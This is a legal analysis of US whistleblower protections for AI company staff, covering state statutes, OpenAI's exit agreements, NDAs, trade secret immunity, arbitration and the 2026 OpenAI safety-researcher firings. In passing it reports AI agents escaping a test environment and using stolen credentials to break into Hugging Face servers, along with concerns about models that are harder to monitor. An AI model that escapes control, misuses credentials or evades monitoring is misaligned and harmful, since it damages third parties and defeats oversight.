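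New York protects a freelance tester or a training engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law better than California does. But New York's RAISE Act doesn't require an anonymous channel, monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors, as California does. A developer that operates in both states may still offer its California channel to everyone.

### Connecticut has a weaker version

At least one other state has enacted whistleblower rules for frontier developers. Section 2 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) has applied since October 1, 2026, to frontier developers that do business in the state. Large developers have until January 1, 2027, to set up an anonymous channel.

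Connecticut's retaliation provision forbids a developer to have a rule, policy or contract that allows it to punish an employee for a protected report, but it doesn't directly forbid the punishment. A developer that had no such policy but fired an evaluator for a protected report could argue that it had complied. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) describes the section as a ban on punishing employees, which is probably what legislators meant, but a company's lawyers would start with the text of the law.

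| | California, SB 53 | Illinois, SB 315 | Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | October 1, 2026 |
| Permitted recipients outside the company | Attorney general, federal authorities | The same, plus the state emergency agency | Not specified |
| Updates to the person who reported | Monthly | Monthly | "Reasonable" |
| Is a model's escape from human control a catastrophic risk in itself? | Yes | Yes | No |
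| Can the worker sue? | Yes | Under the general Whistleblower Act | The section provides only for suits by the attorney general |
| State fine for retaliation | Up to $10,000 | None in SB 315 | Up to $1,000 |

The Connecticut Business & Industry Association objected to adding AI rules on top of the state's "already robust" employee protections, according to its *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, and worked with lawmakers to limit the new rules' scope. Its objection would be more convincing in Illinois, where the general law already protects every employee who reports a serious danger. Even there, the older law doesn't require a company to pass an evaluator's warning to its directors.

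## Can contracts and trade secret law stop a disclosure?

Whistleblower laws mainly stop a company from punishing an employee at work. The company may still sue the employee for breaking a contract or disclosing a trade secret. It usually can't use these lawsuits to stop an employee from confidentially reporting a suspected crime to the government. It can much more easily stop public criticism and warnings about dangers that don't involve breaking the law.

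A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) forbids sharing specified information, such as test results, and most tech workers sign one when they start a job. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is based entirely on public facts. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign both.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On May 17, 2024, the news site Vox revealed agreements that barred former OpenAI employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives (quoted in Willison, 2024). Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was often worth millions of dollars.

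Vested equity is stock-based pay that a worker has already earned, so OpenAI was threatening to take back pay for past work. As a second threat, the company could block former staff from selling their equity, according to Vox's follow-up story, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* discusses. OpenAI was private, so former staff couldn't sell on a stock exchange instead.

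The secrecy clause made the agreements hard to detect. When a safety researcher left and said nothing, outsiders couldn't tell whether she had no complaints or had promised not to voice them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who later helped organize the *Right to Warn* letter, refused to sign an agreement that would have barred him from criticizing OpenAI. TIME put the equity he stood to lose at about $2 million, and by his own estimate it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He could then say publicly that he had lost confidence in OpenAI, but an agreement he had signed when he joined still barred him from sharing the confidential information that might have persuaded the public.

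Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said the clause embarrassed him and wrote that he "did not know this was happening". Vox then published company documents that made that claim harder to believe. One separation letter, which Hasnain quotes, gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested units. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the letter. He told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier.

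Altman's signature was on some of the documents too, and Gizmodo reported that they suggested he did know, though a signature doesn't prove that he read every clause. At least one former employee, Todor Markov, accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to staff about what he had known, Fortune (2025) reported.

OpenAI reversed course on May 23, six days after the first story. In a memo described by NBC Los Angeles (2024), it promised former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) so reported that the release covered only "a majority" of past employees. Mutual clauses tend to come from negotiated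 departures, so the exception may have kept some senior people quiet.

Kokotajlo lost nothing in the end by refusing, but he couldn't have known that when he refused. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) attribute the company's retreat to media coverage and say the law offered him little protection. Bullock and Arnold add that OpenAI's promise did not change the law, so another developer could propose similar terms.

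### The complaint to the SEC

OpenAI whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about the agreements. Their lawyers' letter of July 1, 2024, reached the press through Senator Chuck Grassley's office, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The letter alleged that OpenAI had required staff to waive any whistleblower award and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. It also alleged that the non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reported that the whistleblowers wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement.

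SEC Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

The rule applies to private companies. Exit agreements at Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska, let departing staff talk to government agencies but made some of them give up any reward for doing so. That waiver was enough to violate the rule, and the company agreed to pay $225,000. An SEC official warned that the rule binds "both private and public companies" (SEC, 2023). A clause that requires the employer's permission to talk to the government is considerably worse than Monolith's. If OpenAI's agreements contained the terms the whistleblowers alleged, the case against the company was strong.

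The SEC doesn't appear to have acted on it. On August 1, 2024, Grassley (2024) asked Altman how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since the start of 2023 and how many employees had sought the company's permission to disclose information to federal authorities. No SEC penalty against OpenAI over the agreements has become public since. On May 22, 2026, the SEC announced an action against the shoe retailer Foot Locker, which Regulatory Oversight (2026) identifies as the first under the rule since Paul Atkins became the agency's chair in April 2025. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have examined OpenAI's agreements and dropped the matter.

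The Foot Locker case is still relevant to OpenAI's main defense, that it never took anyone's equity. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc.* (2026), about 148 departing employees had signed agreements that waived whistleblower awards. The SEC knew of no case in which the company had enforced the waiver or anyone had stayed silent because of it. It found a violation anyway, because the clause itself was an impediment.

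Foot Locker paid $148,000, or about $1,000 per agreement. At that rate, a thousand improper agreements would cost a company $1 million, which wouldn't deter a frontier developer. The SEC can impose much larger penalties. J.P. Morgan paid $18 million in January 2024 over agreements with its clients.

Even vigorous enforcement would help only employees who want to talk to the SEC about securities violations. The rule doesn't protect a warning to the public or a report to another agency about a dangerous model.

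### When does a court refuse to enforce an NDA?

American courts normally enforce contracts between competent adults, but they can refuse to enforce a term that violates an important public policy. The Institute for Law & AI notes that courts sometimes refuse to enforce NDAs against legitimate whistleblowers. Whether they do depends largely on who received the information and how much the employee took.

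Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at a California bank, copied documents that he believed showed misconduct and gave some of them to federal regulators. The bank sued him for breaking his confidentiality agreement. In *Erhart v. BofI Holding* (2017), a federal judge let him argue that public policy made the agreement unenforceable against his reports to the government.

Mary Cafasso worked for a defense contractor that she suspected of defrauding the government. When she learned that her job was ending, she copied nearly eleven gigabytes of the company's files. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California held that she had broken her confidentiality agreement. The court left open whether public policy might excuse a whistleblower who took only what she reasonably needed. An AI evaluator who sends a regulator one test report is therefore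 in a much better position than one who downloads the whole evaluation database.

Some statutes restrict contracts that would stop a disclosure. SB 53 bars frontier developers from signing contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, and federal contractors generally may not use confidentiality agreements to stop staff from reporting fraud or waste to investigators. Since 2022, California has also barred exit agreements that stop people from discussing, even publicly, unlawful acts in the workplace. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would void waivers of the rights it creates.

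Nearly all of these limits concern illegal conduct. If a former researcher tells a newspaper about a dangerous but lawful model and reveals confidential test results, a court could well enforce her NDA.

### Why a void agreement still keeps people quiet

A court decides whether an agreement is enforceable only after somebody has broken it, so that person bears the risk that the court will enforce it. Bullock and Arnold point out that the threat of a lawsuit can discourage a whistleblower even if the lawsuit would fail. Few researchers want to spend years in a dispute to find out whether they were allowed to speak. Erhart's dispute with the bank began in 2015, and a jury awarded him $1.5 million for retaliation in 2022.

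After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook (now Meta), published a critical memoir in 2025, the company invoked a non-disparagement contract and obtained an order that stopped her from promoting the book. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*, quotes her on the effect: "You start to rehearse sentences before you say them." Her lawyers allege that Meta monitors her public appearances. Meta disputes her book and her legal case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026).

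People at AI companies can draw their own conclusions from her case, even though it isn't about AI safety. The effect on them is hard to measure because nobody can count the warnings people decided not to give. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the specific allegations around the *Right to Warn* letter thin, and suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain this. That's plausible, though the signatories may also have had few specific incidents to report.

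A company can discourage criticism without any special clause. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over AI safety in September 2026, two months before his equity would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Ordinary vesting rules meant he would get nothing if he left early, so Anthropic didn't have to threaten to take anything from him. A law against non-disparagement agreements wouldn't change those rules.

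### The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act

A company can sue over a disclosed trade secret even if the employee never signed an NDA, and wrongful disclosure can also be a crime. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Model weights and training methods are obvious examples, and unpublished test results may qualify too.

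Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)) has given whistleblowers immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law. It covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. A disclosure outside court must meet three conditions.

To qualify for trade secret immunity, the disclosure must be made "in confidence". An engineer can email a document to a regulator, but she loses the immunity if she posts it online, even if a regulator then reads it.

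The disclosure must go to a lawyer or to a local, state or federal government official. It can reach the official through someone else, but a journalist, an advocacy group or an outside AI researcher doesn't count as the final recipient. The official can work for any agency, so the list of recipients is broader than SB 53's.

To qualify for immunity, the disclosure must be made "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". Someone who also uses the documents to win a job at a competitor has a second purpose. The violation need only be suspected, so an honest mistake about it doesn't necessarily end the immunity.

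The immunity requires the same purpose when the recipient is a lawyer. An employee who shows a lawyer a secret test result to find out whether a release was illegal has a good argument that she is investigating a suspected violation. If she already knows the release was legal and only wants advice on how to warn people, the immunity may not cover the conversation. She can reduce the risk by first describing the problem in general terms.

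Under a separate rule, an employee who sues for retaliation over reporting a suspected violation can give trade secrets to her lawyer and use them in the case, provided she files any document containing them under seal.

The immunity may not end a lawsuit quickly. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken boxes of documents and given them to his lawyer. He invoked the immunity, but the court refused to dismiss the case at the start because it didn't yet know exactly what he had taken or whether he had used it for anything else. An employee therefore has reason to keep a record of which documents she took, why she needed them, and who received them.

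The act also requires employers to mention the immunity in confidentiality contracts. An employer that doesn't can still sue, but it can't collect punitive damages or legal fees under the act from an employee who never got the notice.

Finally, the immunity applies to trade secret law and doesn't mention contracts. A company could drop its trade secret claim and sue for breach of the NDA instead, and the case would again depend on the uncertain public policy test.

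### A warning about a lawful danger

The third condition excludes the kind of report that worries AI safety advocates most. The New York evaluator's company lawfully released a model that helps with biological weapons. If he sends the test results to the state attorney general in confidence, he meets the first two conditions, but he has no immunity because he doesn't suspect a violation.

New York's general whistleblower law would probably still forbid the company to fire him. But protection from dismissal doesn't prevent a trade secret lawsuit, and a state can't grant immunity from a federal claim. He could argue that a company has no right to secrecy about a danger to the public, or that the lawsuit is itself retaliation. Either argument might succeed, but he would have to defend himself in court to make it.

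Trade secret law doesn't stop an employee from warning anyone, as long as the warning doesn't reveal a trade secret. The employee could write that the company's newest model poses a serious biological risk and that the attorney general should ask for the results of a particular test, but leave out the prompts, methods and detailed scores. Even a short warning could break a broad NDA, though, and an official may not act on an alarming claim without evidence.

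| What the evaluator does | Does the federal immunity apply? |
|---|---|
| Sends the results to the attorney general in confidence, because he suspects the company broke its published safety framework | Yes, if SB 53 or another law requires the company to follow the framework |
| Sends the same results because the model is dangerous but legal | No |
| Shows the results to a lawyer to find out whether the release was illegal | Probably |
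| Gives a newspaper secret evidence of a crime | No |
| Publicly criticizes the company's safety culture without revealing any secret | He doesn't need it, but a non-disparagement agreement could still apply |

As the first row shows, the new violations that state AI laws create also expand the federal immunity, even though Congress hasn't changed it.

### Arbitration clauses

An arbitration clause doesn't forbid workers to report a danger, but it can keep a later retaliation claim out of court. The worker agrees in advance to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead. There is no jury, the hearing is normally private, and a court can overturn the result only on narrow grounds.

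Sarbanes-Oxley bans clauses that require employees to arbitrate its retaliation claims. Dodd-Frank's retaliation provision has no such ban, and two federal appeals courts have sent claims under it to arbitration, in *Khazin v. TD Ameritrade* (2014) and *Daly v. Citigroup* (2019). An employee of a listed AI developer who sues under both laws could therefore have the Sarbanes-Oxley claim heard in court and the Dodd-Frank claim sent to arbitration. An employee of OpenAI, which is still private, might have only the Dodd-Frank claim.

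State claims can usually be sent to arbitration too, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state laws that single out arbitration agreements. California passed a law to stop employers from making arbitration a condition of employment, but a federal appeals court blocked it in *Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2023). A fired evaluator who signed an arbitration clause may therefore have to take her SB 53 claim to an arbitrator.

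Arbitration can have advantages for the worker. It can be faster than a lawsuit, and California courts require an employer that imposes it to pay most of the costs and to allow enough exchange of evidence for a fair hearing. A whistleblower who wants another job in the industry may also welcome the privacy. But an arbitrator's decision doesn't bind later courts, so if most of the early SB 53 cases go to arbitration, it may remain unclear for years which engineers count as covered employees.

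Arbitrators can also silence people. The order against Wynn-Williams came from an emergency arbitrator, not a judge.

An arbitration clause doesn't bind a government agency that never signed it, so regulators can still investigate and bring their own cases. Sayidali and colleagues report that current federal proposals on AI whistleblowers would bar arbitration clauses signed before a dispute.

### What companies can reasonably keep secret

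AI companies have good reasons to use NDAs, since a competitor could otherwise obtain their model weights and research secrets by hiring the right employee. The Institute for Law & AI warns that developers would then have less reason to invest in research. The loss could also be permanent, since a company can't recall weights once other people have copied them.

An employee who published the exact prompts that get a model to help with a biological weapon might mean to warn people, but would also give instructions to anyone who wanted to build one. Foreign governments could use a detailed account of a dangerous capability to reproduce it.

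These arguments justify NDAs that cover weights, methods and dangerous details. They are much weaker as reasons to block a confidential report to a government official, though officials can leak and agencies can be hacked. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a secure government channel for AI reports could address some of the industry's concerns.

None of these arguments justifies OpenAI's lifelong ban on criticism. A former employee who says that the company rushes its safety tests, and relies only on public facts, gives competitors nothing they can use. Non-disparagement clauses are legitimate in the settlement of a genuine dispute, when both sides want to stop attacking each other, but that doesn't justify demanding one from everyone who leaves and withholding their pay until they sign.

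### What developers promise in their own policies

Since the OpenAI controversy, developers have made some voluntary promises. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and in mid-2025 it was still the only leading developer to have published its full whistleblowing policy. The policy offers an anonymous hotline, prohibits retaliation, and recognizes employees' right to go to government agencies.

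Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024, one of its founders acknowledged this and told people who had signed them that they were free to discuss safety concerns. In the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (its main safety policy) in force during 2025, Anthropic promised that non-disparagement terms would not stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly, and that staff would have an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. The promise about public criticism goes further than any of the whistleblower statutes, which mostly protect reports to the government or inside the company, but it doesn't release anyone from confidentiality.

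Anthropic's stock market listing adds a duty, because Nasdaq requires listed companies to publish a code of conduct that protects people who report questionable behavior. Alphabet, Google's parent, already has a code that forbids retaliation for reporting possible violations of the law or the code. These codes deal mainly with misconduct, so they may not help an employee whose only complaint is that a lawful model is too dangerous.

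In November 2026, Google DeepMind researchers were still asking the company to remove contract clauses that they said could silence warnings about AI, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Jornal 24 Horas' *Funcionários do Google querem ‘revelar a verdade sobre a IA’* (2026) reported that dozens of staff in Britain had discussed the clauses on an internal platform. Google replied that it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has changed its contracts for new hires, but the older contracts are still in dispute, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). British law will probably govern most of these contracts, but the researchers' objection would be just as sound in California. If Google doesn't intend to enforce the old clauses, it would lose very little by deleting them, and people who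 signed them would no longer have to trust the company not to change its mind.

A company can usually rewrite a policy much more easily than a contract. California's Supreme Court held in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) that an employer may end even a job security policy of indefinite length if it gives reasonable notice and doesn't take away benefits workers have already earned. A researcher who wants to rely on a promise that she may speak after leaving should therefore try to get it written into her own agreement.

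## Who and what does existing law leave unprotected?

Advocates for AI whistleblowers have identified six main gaps in existing law. States have partly closed the best-known one, the lack of protection for employees who report dangers that involve no violation of law. They have done very little for employees who discuss a concern with an outside safety organization. That gap became much more prominent in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute that was partly about their contacts outside the company.

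### Dangers that break no law

*Right to Warn* (2024) centers on the lack of protection for employees who report dangers that break no law. The Institute for Law & AI calls this the most important gap in California's general whistleblower statute. New York's law already covered such dangers in 2024, and Illinois and California have since added some protection.

In California, the gap in protection now mainly affects staff outside the safety teams, whom SB 53 probably doesn't cover. Whistleblower laws for federal contractors may still protect them if their company sells to the federal government.

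The gap also affects safety staff whose concern doesn't fit SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. Suppose an evaluator finds that a chatbot often encourages suicidal users to kill themselves. Many people could die, but in separate incidents, so SB 53 probably wouldn't protect a warning about it. An evaluator in New York who gave the same warning would have a good claim.

A law that protects employees who warn about lawful risks would still let management decide how much of that risk to accept, which employers can argue is its job. The company could still release the model, but it could not punish the person who objected. Developers with staff in New York have worked under such a rule since 2022, so it would be hard for them to argue that the same rule is unworkable in San Francisco.

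### Outside evaluators and others who aren't employees

An outside evaluator may see misconduct that the developer's managers would rather hide. Gitau and colleagues give the example of a lab that reports only some of its test results, sets up a test that will predictably understate what a model can do, or misrepresents results to a regulator. But the evaluator usually works for another organization, and most whistleblower laws cover only what an employer does to its own workers.

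An early version of SB 53 covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, a scope the Institute for Law & AI considered close to ideal. The final law covers only employees, so a freelance tester has to rely on other laws, such as New York's.

Evaluators also have rights against their own employers. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code doesn't specify who must have broken the law. Suppose an evaluator in San Francisco tells the attorney general that a developer lied in a report required by SB 53, and her firm fires her for fear of losing a client. She could sue the firm, but she couldn't use the section to make the developer restore the firm's access.

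Company policies may not help outsiders either. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, asked developers about their whistleblowing policies, xAI said it kept its policy private because the policy applied only to xAI employees.

Evaluators arguably need less protection, because they don't depend on the developer for a job and their organizations can publish what they find. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in the evaluation nonprofit METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, six days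 of access, and critics thought METR got too little time and access.

METR's investigation shows that an evaluator can publicly criticize a developer without a whistleblower law. But METR could investigate only because OpenAI gave it access, which OpenAI doesn't have to do again.

### Reports to safety groups, journalists and the public

According to Nolan, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote after the OpenAI firings that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organizations, and that there probably shouldn't be one.

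Gitau and colleagues would protect some disclosures to the public, for example when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. They point out that other countries' laws already protect people who go public about serious risks. They call this unprecedented in the United States, although the 1980 law on asbestos in schools protects employees who alert the public, and federal employees can sometimes go to the press. In 2003, federal air marshal Robert MacLean told a reporter that the government was taking marshals off certain flights to save money, soon after it had warned of a possible hijacking. The Supreme Court ruled for him in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) because no statute specifically prohibited the disclosure. An engineer at a private AI company has no equivalent right.

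Insiders at AI companies go to the press anyway, and AIWI reports that anonymous disclosures through journalists are now far more common than public ones. AIWI's collection of cases includes 16 people who stayed anonymous and six who spoke publicly. Anonymity is usually the only protection for those who use it, because a company that identifies a journalist's source can normally fire that person.

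The case against protecting disclosures to safety groups is fairly strong. Anyone can start a safety group, including a competitor or a foreign government, and a private group has no general legal duty to keep a developer's secrets. The case is much weaker when the developer has brought the group in as an evaluator, because it has already chosen to trust the group with sensitive information. METR was such an evaluator for OpenAI when OpenAI fired the employee who had been METR's technical contact.

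### The OpenAI firings

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in the week of September 28, 2026. It made its first public statement on October 1, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

All three worked on safety. Korbak was METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni also took part in it. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to preserve "monitorability", meaning people's ability to check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

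OpenAI says the three researchers it fired violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. On October 9 the company called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company did not give details.

Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with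 Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. They posted their account on October 8 in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that they didn't believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

Each of the three gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he kept board members and executives informed about his work with other companies and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He also said he was told he had lost the company's trust by "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).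 Wang had access to an executive's email account because she had helped with recruiting. She wrote that she had asked the IT department to remove her access, that it failed to do so, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported the mistake within minutes.

The three also denied being the source of a story in The Information, a technology news site, about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They argued they had no motive, because the story had damaged their work on the subject.

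In the dispute between OpenAI and the researchers Korbak and Balesni, both sides treat contact with outsiders as important, but they disagree about whether the company's rules allowed it and whether anything confidential was shared. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say the company was still writing its rules during the Hugging Face investigation. A written policy that predated the conversations would support OpenAI, while messages in which managers approved them would support the researchers.

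On October 29, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about what they called the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". According to Constantin, they asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by November 13. They asked what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

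The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on August 31.

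OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an answer to the October letter. A letter from individual members of Congress is only a request, so the company can legally ignore it. Rep. Greg Casar's office had already complained in September that OpenAI was unwilling to provide information members had requested.

### Which law could apply to the firings?

Suppose OpenAI fired the three researchers, as they say, over conversations that were part of their jobs. Section 1102.5 wouldn't protect their conversations with METR and Redwood Research, because both are private organizations. SB 53 wouldn't either, though the researchers were probably covered employees. Whether OpenAI had approved the conversations makes no difference under either law. An at-will employer can generally fire someone for doing what their manager asked unless a specific law forbids it.

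The researchers might have better claims based on what they told people inside OpenAI. Balesni discussed monitorability with executives. If he gave them information showing a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, such as a model evading its developer's control, SB 53 could protect that report. Korbak helped investigate a break-in that used stolen credentials and may have violated computer crime laws. Section 1102.5 protects an internal report of a suspected violation even when reporting it is part of the employee's job.

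They would still have to show that these internal reports contributed to the firings. That would be hard if, as Korbak and Balesni say, OpenAI told them it objected to their outside conversations.

Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer from firing someone because it believes they may go to the government. California's attorney general issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI the same week as the firings, as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models. If OpenAI had fired the three because it expected them to help the state investigate violations, that would probably be illegal even if they had never contacted the state. The three didn't allege this motive in their letter.

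A more creative argument would use the state's rule against firings that violate public policy. SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The researchers could argue that firing staff for working with those third parties undermines the policy behind this requirement. A court might well answer that SB 53 only requires developers to describe outside assessments, not to cooperate with them.

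Federal law adds little protection. OpenAI isn't a listed company, so the Sarbanes-Oxley Act probably doesn't apply, and the Dodd-Frank Act would protect employees only if they reported to the SEC. The laws covering federal contractors protect employees who report danger, but don't list private evaluators among the permitted recipients.

If OpenAI is right that the three mishandled sensitive information, no whistleblower statute would protect that conduct. If the information included trade secrets, OpenAI might be able to sue them, and the federal immunity wouldn't cover disclosures to a private group.

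Even then, the firings could be illegal if protected internal reports had also contributed to them. OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the researchers for the mishandling alone. Its defense would be much weaker if it had kept other employees who opened an executive's email by mistake or used disappearing messages with outsiders.

Wang, Korbak and Balesni asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. The company could do that without a change in the law. If current employees made the same request together, the National Labor Relations Act might protect them, because a vague rule that can cost people their jobs is arguably a working condition.

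### No specialist government office

The Institute for Law & AI recommends that any federal AI whistleblower law create a hotline or designate an office to receive reports. Railroad and truck safety laws already direct an agency to set up a process for reporting security problems. The European Union has opened a reporting channel at its AI Office, and Gitau and colleagues call this channel the first in the world to specialize in AI.

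The lack of such an office in the United States is partly a practical problem, because employees can already send some reports to people who would understand them. Under SB 53, a covered employee in California can report a danger to a "federal authority", which probably includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the center isn't a regulator and can't order a company to delay a release.

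Ordinary agencies can investigate AI companies and have begun to do so. Besides the California subpoena, the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. But these investigations followed incidents that were already public, so they don't show that an official with no AI background would recognize an alarming test result in a confidential email.

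Much of the relevant expertise is in private groups such as METR. An employee may therefore have to choose between an evaluator who would understand the evidence but can't legally protect them and an agency whose staff might not know how to act on it.

The Institute for Law & AI suggests that such an office could be the only protected recipient, to ease companies' fears about trade secrets. That seems too restrictive for most reports, because it would remove protection from an engineer who told only her manager.

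### Proving retaliation

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to the planned launch of an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. She had warned that it would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation weren't effective enough, according to Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove that her firing was retaliation.

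At least in California, the contributing-factor test and 90-day presumption make the standard of proof less of an obstacle than this suggests. But OpenAI has given another reason for the firing, and evidence for it could defeat the presumption. A court would have to look at when the discrimination complaint arrived, who investigated it, and what happened to other employees facing similar accusations, and the company would hold nearly all of that evidence.

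Her claim might also fail before the question of proof arises, because section 1102.5 doesn't protect a warning that a lawful product will harm its users, and "adult mode" falls far outside SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. Her warning about child exploitation is more likely to be protected, because strict criminal laws apply in that area and she might reasonably have suspected a violation.

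Retaliation can be much harder to prove under federal laws with a but-for test. Gitau and colleagues want a 90-day presumption in federal law as well.

The usual objection is that employees who expect to be fired could file a report to protect themselves. Some probably would, but an employer could rebut the presumption with records from before the report.

Disappearing messages may keep a whistleblower's conversations private, but they can also destroy the only evidence of what she told her manager and when. An employee who raises a concern in a meeting would be wise to follow up with a short email.

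### Equity and visas

A retaliation law may not fully compensate someone who receives much of their pay in shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data in which the median Anthropic engineer earns about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of that (about $245,000 to $317,000) in equity. Shares usually vest over several years, so an employee who is fired can lose a great deal of pay that they expected but had not yet earned.

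Most whistleblower statutes don't mention equity. Courts have sometimes awarded compensation for lost shares, but they often consider the amount speculative, and a California appeals court held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options aren't wages. Gitau and colleagues estimate that a remedy without equity might cover only 20% to 30% of the real loss. Anthropic's shares have had a market price since November 2026, which makes lost equity there somewhat easier to value. Someone fired by OpenAI would still have to convince a court of the value of shares in a private company.

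The risk of losing a visa can deter whistleblowers more than the risk of losing money. Many employees of frontier developers need an employer's sponsorship to stay in the country, most often through an H-1B visa for skilled workers. Someone who loses such a job usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. A retaliation case can take years, so even a worker who wins may have to leave the country before the decision.

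Existing law only partly protects H-1B workers from retaliation. New York's general whistleblower statute treats a threat to report a worker to the immigration authorities as retaliation. But a developer doesn't need to make that threat, because an employer that fires an H-1B worker is normally required to notify the authorities anyway. Federal law provides for H-1B workers to look for another job if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a breach of the visa program's rules, but it has no similar provision for those who report a dangerous model.

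A famous AI researcher is probably in enough demand to find another sponsor quickly. A junior engineer whose former employer describes her as untrustworthy is less likely to find one, particularly in a field with so few frontier developers.

### Do employees know and trust their channels?

No published survey appears to give reliable figures on whether staff at frontier developers know about their reporting channels or trust them. AIWI and Coventry University have designed a survey for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI asks them what concerns they could raise, what stops them from speaking up, and which channels they would use. It plans to publish a report.

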